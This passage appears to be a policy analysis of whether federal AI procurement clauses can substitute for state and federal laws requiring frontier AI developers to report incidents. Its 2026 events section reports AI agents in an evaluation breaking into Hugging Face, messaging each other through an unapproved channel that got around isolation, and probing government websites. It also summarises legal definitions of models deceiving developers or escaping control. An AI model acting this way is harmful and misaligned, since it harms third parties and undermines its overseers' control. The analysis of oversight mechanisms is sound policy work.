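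Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, an agency must generally publish a procurement policy for public comment at least 60 days before it takes effect if the policy would significantly affect people outside the agency or impose significant costs on contractors. In an emergency, the policy can take effect sooner, but only temporarily.

*Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the leading case on regulations issued without public comment, also concerned reports from contractors. Chrysler had to give the government information about its workforce because it held federal contracts, and Labor Department regulations allowed officials to release such information publicly. The Supreme Court held that these regulations lacked the force of law, partly because the department had issued them without notice and comment. The case may also reassure developers about handing over trade secrets, since an agency needs legal authority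 to publish them.

To add a clause about internal models, GSA would have to publish it and take comments from the companies again. The comments on its June draft would do little to help defend the clause, because that draft covered only models that process Government Data. An agency that negotiates a similar term in a single contract can usually avoid this procedure, since it isn't setting a general policy.

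The First Amendment applies even when a company is free to decline the government's money. Congress once required most groups that received certain funds for fighting HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) because it controlled what the groups said outside the program the government was funding.

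Reports on models the government doesn't buy also fall outside what it is paying for. But the groups in that case had to profess a belief, while a developer would be reporting facts, which courts generally let the government require more easily. The clause would be legally safer if it asked for test scores and dates than if it asked the developer to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because those reports would reveal the companies' opinions on disputed subjects.

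The First Amendment may also limit how the government can respond to a refusal. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said that county officials had ended his contract because he criticized them. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must weigh the government's interests as a buyer. The Court left open whether companies bidding for a first contract have the same protection.

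Lin held that the government could not claim this more lenient treatment against Anthropic, because banning private companies from dealing with a supplier goes far beyond managing a contract. If a developer refused the reporting clause, an agency would face much less legal risk by buying from someone else. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would allow a harsher response if the ruling stands and the agency can connect the refusal to a risk in a system it uses.

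The Pentagon could avoid several of these limits by putting the reporting duty in an "other transaction" agreement, where the usual rules on commercial clauses do not apply. The First Amendment would still apply, and the developer would have to agree to the term.

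## Can contract terms replace a legal duty to report?

Unlike a reporting law, a disclosure term in a contract binds a developer only if the developer agrees to it. California and New York have passed reporting laws for frontier developers, and the federal government imposed its own reporting requirement from 2023 until early 2025.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or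 serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these larger companies must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. No known federal contract requires anything similar.

All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

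- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior

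These definitions leave out some serious events. If an intruder copied a new model's weights from a research cluster and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it to California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its final version follows California's law in most respects but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

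The federal duty to report came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and their red-team results. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

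| | Contract terms (GSA clause and defense incident clause) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal duty of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Companies that sign, and some subcontractors | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Developers above 10^26 operations |
| Internal models | Only if an incident reaches protected government data or systems | Regular risk summaries; incidents also count | Broadly as in California | Covered from the start of training |
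| Trigger | Security incident affecting protected data or systems; under the GSA clause, also a weakened safeguard | Critical safety incident; release of a model; regular schedule | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Training a model above the threshold |
| Deadline | 72 hours for incidents; 7 days for weakened safeguards | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours for incidents | Quarterly, as proposed |
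| Recipient | Contracting officer (GSA); Pentagon website (defense) | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Commerce Department |
| Verification | Agency tests of the purchased model; Pentagon forensic access after an incident | No inspections; protection for employees who speak up | Review by the new office | Follow-up questions |
| Penalty | Lost payment, termination, exclusion, False Claims Act damages | Up to $1 million per violation, for larger developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Criminal penalties for willful violations |
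| Publicity | Usually none | Incident reports confidential; yearly anonymized summary from 2027; frameworks and release reports public | Yearly public report by the office | Confidential |
| Durability | Until the agency changes the clause; signed contracts keep their terms | Until repeal or federal preemption | Until repeal or federal preemption | Revoked after 15 months |

The 2023 duty was the only one of these that required developers to tell the government about training runs as they happened. California relies on developers' published frameworks, which Brookings notes must describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models. These descriptions are likely to be general, since detailed ones would help thieves.

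Contracts allow stronger verification than California's law. An agency can test the model it bought, and the Pentagon can ask for access to equipment after an incident. California relies on the developer's own account, a ban on materially false statements, and employees who report problems. Its law bars developers from punishing employees who manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A federal agency could therefore learn about a problem through the state law, without any contract.

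### Three events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part and that they had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

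The GSA clause took effect three months later, but even if it had already been in OpenAI's contracts, the company probably would not have had to notify anyone. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) quotes the trigger as an incident "affecting an LLM used in the performance of the contract" that may also affect Government Data. But in July the model caused the incident, and the attack is not known to have reached Government Data.

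If Hugging Face had been handling Government Data as a subcontractor on a covered contract, the flow-down terms could instead have required it to report the intrusion. The contracting officer would then have heard about it from the victim, which at first did not know whose agents had broken in.

The defense clause's definition of an incident covers the break-in, but a contractor has to report only incidents that affect its own covered systems, the defense information on those systems, or its ability to provide critical support. OpenAI would have had to notify the Pentagon only if the agents had also endangered one of these.

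California's law was in force, but it is unclear whether it applied. The agents carried out a cyberattack, but the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion and nobody is known to have been hurt, so the remaining question is whether the provision on deceiving the developer applied. The agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, which looks like a way around a control. OpenAI could reply that getting around a control is not the same as deceiving the company. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because the evaluation measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception.

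If the provision applied, OpenAI had until August 4 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public might not know whether it did, because the state's public records law does not cover these reports. In New York, a developer facing the same event in January 2027 would have much the same question to answer, but would have to answer it within 72 hours. The 2023 federal duty would have required OpenAI to report the results of its cyber tests whether or not the provision applied, though perhaps months afterwards.

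OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed U.S. government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell the government, even though the government was the target. An ordinary government website is not Government Data under the GSA clause, and the defense clause protects contractors' systems, not government websites. Probing a website doesn't meet any of California's four definitions unless the agents deceived OpenAI in the process.

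Even if the GSA clause had applied, OpenAI would have notified the official managing its contract, who might not work for the agency whose website the agents had probed. The probed agency's security staff could have seen the traffic in their logs but might not have been able to tell who sent it.

The remaining event was a test result. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities in the company's safety policy, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The incident clauses would not have applied, because a test result is not a security incident. GSA's notice of weakened safeguards would have applied only if an agency was already using the model under a contract.

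If OpenAI was using Astra internally and had assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it had to send California a confidential summary of that assessment, normally within three months. It also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deployed the model, and it began deployment on September 3. The state could therefore have received the confidential summary after the release. A quarterly report under the 2023 duty might have come just as late.

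OpenAI announced the result sooner than any of these laws required. The federal government may have known even earlier, since Sam Altman says the company submitted Astra under the voluntary testing framework. But on the known facts, neither contract clause would have required OpenAI to give notice after any of the three events.

### The case for contracts

Contract terms can take effect quickly by federal standards. GSA's clause took seven months from first draft to taking effect, while Congress has not replaced the 2023 duty in almost two years. Even after a statute passes, it can take years to have any effect. In 2022, Congress required critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the rules needed to put this duty into effect were still pending in late September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical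 Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

States can legislate faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and the statute itself set the definitions and deadlines, so developers did not have to wait for detailed regulations. Contracts therefore have a clear speed advantage over Congress, but not over a determined state legislature.

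The executive branch can write contract terms without new legislation, which helps when Congress is divided. But a duty to report on research models might still require legislation.

Contracts also give the government financial leverage over developers because it is paying them. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation, about half of what the Pentagon had visibly committed to each of its 2025 awards. A contractor can lose the whole contract and face triple damages for false claims. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Rule On CUI And CUI Incident Reporting Would Create New Requirements* (2026), the Justice Department has recovered over $80 million in cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act since October 2021.

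GSA added another sanction in July 2026 with a clause that lets it remove a product or end a contract over a supply chain risk that cannot reasonably be reduced. Mondaq's *GSA Introduces New Provision And Clause On Supply Chain Risk Monitoring* (2026) advises contractors to consider voluntarily disclosing potential risks and a plan for dealing with them. The threat of removal could thus prompt some disclosures that no contract term specifically requires.

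These sanctions are weaker against a frontier developer than they appear. If an agency paid only the $1 introductory price, triple damages would be trivial, and only the separate penalty for each false claim would matter. A fine under SB 53 does not depend on how much the government paid.

Contracts can also reach companies that a law on developers leaves out. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so a cloud provider that only hosts one, or an integrator that builds it into a product, has no duties under it. These companies may be the first to see an intrusion. In June 2026, the council that writes the FAR proposed a government-wide rule on sensitive unclassified information under which such companies, as subcontractors, would report incidents directly to the government, as well as to the contracting officer and the companies above them in the contracting chain.

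That proposal avoids the loss of information that occurs when each company reports only to its own customer. But it would apply only to incidents involving the government's sensitive information. The government would still depend on the developer to learn about its other work. SB 53 is a more direct way to get that information because it places the reporting duty on the company that has it.

Contracts are most useful in classified settings. A state emergency office is not equipped to receive details of a failure on a secret military network. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract. Only the federal government can require a useful report in such cases, and for now it would have to do so through a contract.

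That exception could also reduce what California learns. If a classified agreement forbids a developer from discussing an incident with anyone outside the Pentagon, the developer could argue that the secrecy term overrides its duty to tell the state. A federal reporting law could provide a secure channel for classified details, so this problem supports federal involvement more than it supports the use of contracts.

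### The case against

A contract can't bind a company that doesn't sell to the government. Tillipman replies that the major frontier developers are already federal suppliers and want more federal business. That is a good answer for now, but the government can drop a supplier, as it did when it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A foreign developer that publishes its weights may never seek a federal contract. State officials would also have trouble enforcing a reporting law against such a company, but the law would still cover a large American developer that lost or gave up its federal sales.

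Models that are not for sale are harder to cover by contract, because both clauses largely exclude them. An agency could try to negotiate broader terms, but no published agreement contains them. SB 53 covers these models, but the company writes its own summary, which may reveal little because the law doesn't say how long or detailed it must be. The law also requires a summary only when the company has made an assessment.

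Contract notices also go to many different officials. One contracting officer may hear about a security incident, another about a weakened safeguard and a third about a foreign version of the same model, and none of them has to combine these notices. Under the defense incident clause, by contrast, every contractor reports to the same Pentagon website. GSA could adopt a similar arrangement, but someone who knows enough about AI to see a pattern would have to read the reports.

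A buyer may not want to act on bad news. If hundreds of analysts use a model every day, the official in charge of the contract has a reason to accept the developer's view that a weakened filter is immaterial, because suspending the model would hurt the agency's own staff first.

Others can partly correct for this, since the Justice Department and the developer's own employees can bring false claims cases. The government will also drop a supplier over an issue it cares enough about. Tillipman points to a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that tells defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies. But a supplier that avoids open conflict with those policies might never face that threat, even if its incident reports are poor. A state attorney general does not have to worry about losing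 access to a developer's model, although California has its own reasons to keep AI companies content, including jobs and tax revenue.

Finally, an administration can withdraw or weaken contract rules without Congress. GSA narrowed its clause before it took effect. The June version would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice before changing model providers or reducing their data protections, according to Parker Poe (2026), but the main published accounts of the final clause don't mention that duty. The Pentagon has also halted the next phase of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests one likely reason is that companies struggle to meet the existing standards.

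An administration could also keep the terms and use them for other purposes. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use the GSA clause's tests for "unsolicited ideological content" to reject suppliers over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology has a similar concern about the clause's duty to make reasonable efforts toward accurate answers. A developer that expects officials to use its documents in a political dispute will probably write them more cautiously.

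Tillipman disagrees about durability, arguing that federal risk frameworks tend to outlast the administrations that create them. FedRAMP, which began as guidance and is now law, supports her view. The CMMC halt is evidence against it, at least for requirements that burden many suppliers. A reporting duty can also disappear quickly if it rests on an executive order. The 2023 duty was based on the Defense Production Act, but Congress had never told the president to use the act for this purpose, so the next president could end the duty on his first day. SB 53 is harder to remove, though Congress could override it.

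### What agencies do with what they learn

Some evidence supports the fear that information will stay with individual contracting officers. In April 2025, OMB told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI, including useful contract language, through an online repository run by GSA. In April 2026, GAO reported that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA, were not prepared to do so. None had a policy requiring officials to collect these lessons systematically.

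GAO chose 13 AI acquisitions for close study: four each at Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. It read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, along with program documents, and interviewed the officials involved. It also reviewed the agencies' AI policies and spoke with senior acquisition leaders. It also included the Commerce Department when it examined buying methods and common problems.

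Some of the missing lessons would have been easy to record. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a system that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, then retired it in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons from it, although the department had several other AI acquisitions for suicide prevention.

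Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they said. FEMA later extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and other staff who used the same contract might not have known about the weakness. By February 2026, Homeland Security said it had retired the system.

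FEMA staff also could not share the model's results with other federal and state partners, because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. A disclosure term can fail in the same way. If a developer supplies a test report for one agency's use only, the official who receives it may be unable to share it, even with someone who urgently needs it.

Two programs did better by drawing on earlier purchases. Officials at Maven, a military program that uses AI to find possible targets in images, learned that their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable, so they wrote more specific ones into later contracts. For its USAi platform, GSA reused terms that had worked before. Both programs could do this because they kept buying similar systems. An agency making its first AI purchase has no such experience, and officials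 at all the selected agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

GAO's sample does not represent all federal AI purchases, and most of the 13 systems had little to do with frontier developers. All the contracts predate the current OMB and GSA rules. GAO also studied lessons about buying, not reports of safety incidents, which officials might treat more urgently. But an agency that doesn't record its own model's known faults is unlikely to be good at combining its notices with another agency's.

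GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require officials to collect lessons and submit them to GSA's repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. If the agencies follow through, a contracting officer will be able to find out which disclosure terms other agencies obtained. The repository would not show current incidents at a particular developer unless agencies also submitted the incident notices.

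### Combining contracts and law

Some of these weaknesses would remain even if every contract had excellent terms, so several proposals connect contracts to a central office or a statute.

GSA's March 2026 draft would have required contractors to report incidents to CISA as well as to the contracting officer (Holland & Knight, 2026). As a central recipient, CISA could then have compared incidents across agencies. MeriTalk's account of the final clause names only the contracting officer as the recipient of notices about violations. A House draft of the next defense authorization act proposes a central Pentagon program for AI incidents.

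Tillipman, who wants CAISI to run the public testing standard, has also argued for a central testing staff that could help agencies on demand before they deploy a system. Her proposal is more about testing than incident notices, but the same office could also receive the notices. It could then check whether a weakened safeguard reported by one agency matched a fault its own testers had found. She accepts that Congress would have to give the office more money and a firmer legal basis.

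A central recipient would gather the scattered notices, but it would receive only what the contracts require. Congress could go further by making disclosure a condition of sale, much as Tillipman suggests for testing. She calls a purchasing statute the cleanest of her three routes. A later administration could not repeal such a statute by memorandum.

Senator Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act comes close to making a sale to the Pentagon trigger a legal duty to report incidents beyond those involving the product sold. Its definition of an incident includes the theft of weights from models the Pentagon has not bought. A developer could still avoid the duty by not selling to the Pentagon, so the bill would not fully replace a general reporting law.

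California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but failing to meet it violates state law. GSA's current clause would not qualify, because it covers incidents involving Government Data and not the four kinds on California's list. If GSA added those incidents and the state designated the clause, a developer could meet both requirements with one report. A developer that failed to report could then lose its federal contract and face a state penalty of up to $1 million.

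Agencies could also use contracts to obtain reports that developers already write for California. The state may pass incident reports on to the federal government, but the law doesn't expressly permit it to share the confidential summaries about internal models. A contract could require the developer to send a copy to CAISI. Developers might object that no private customer asks for these summaries and that extra copies increase the risk of a leak. But sending an existing summary would take little extra work, and it would give federal officials a regular source of information about models that no agency has bought.
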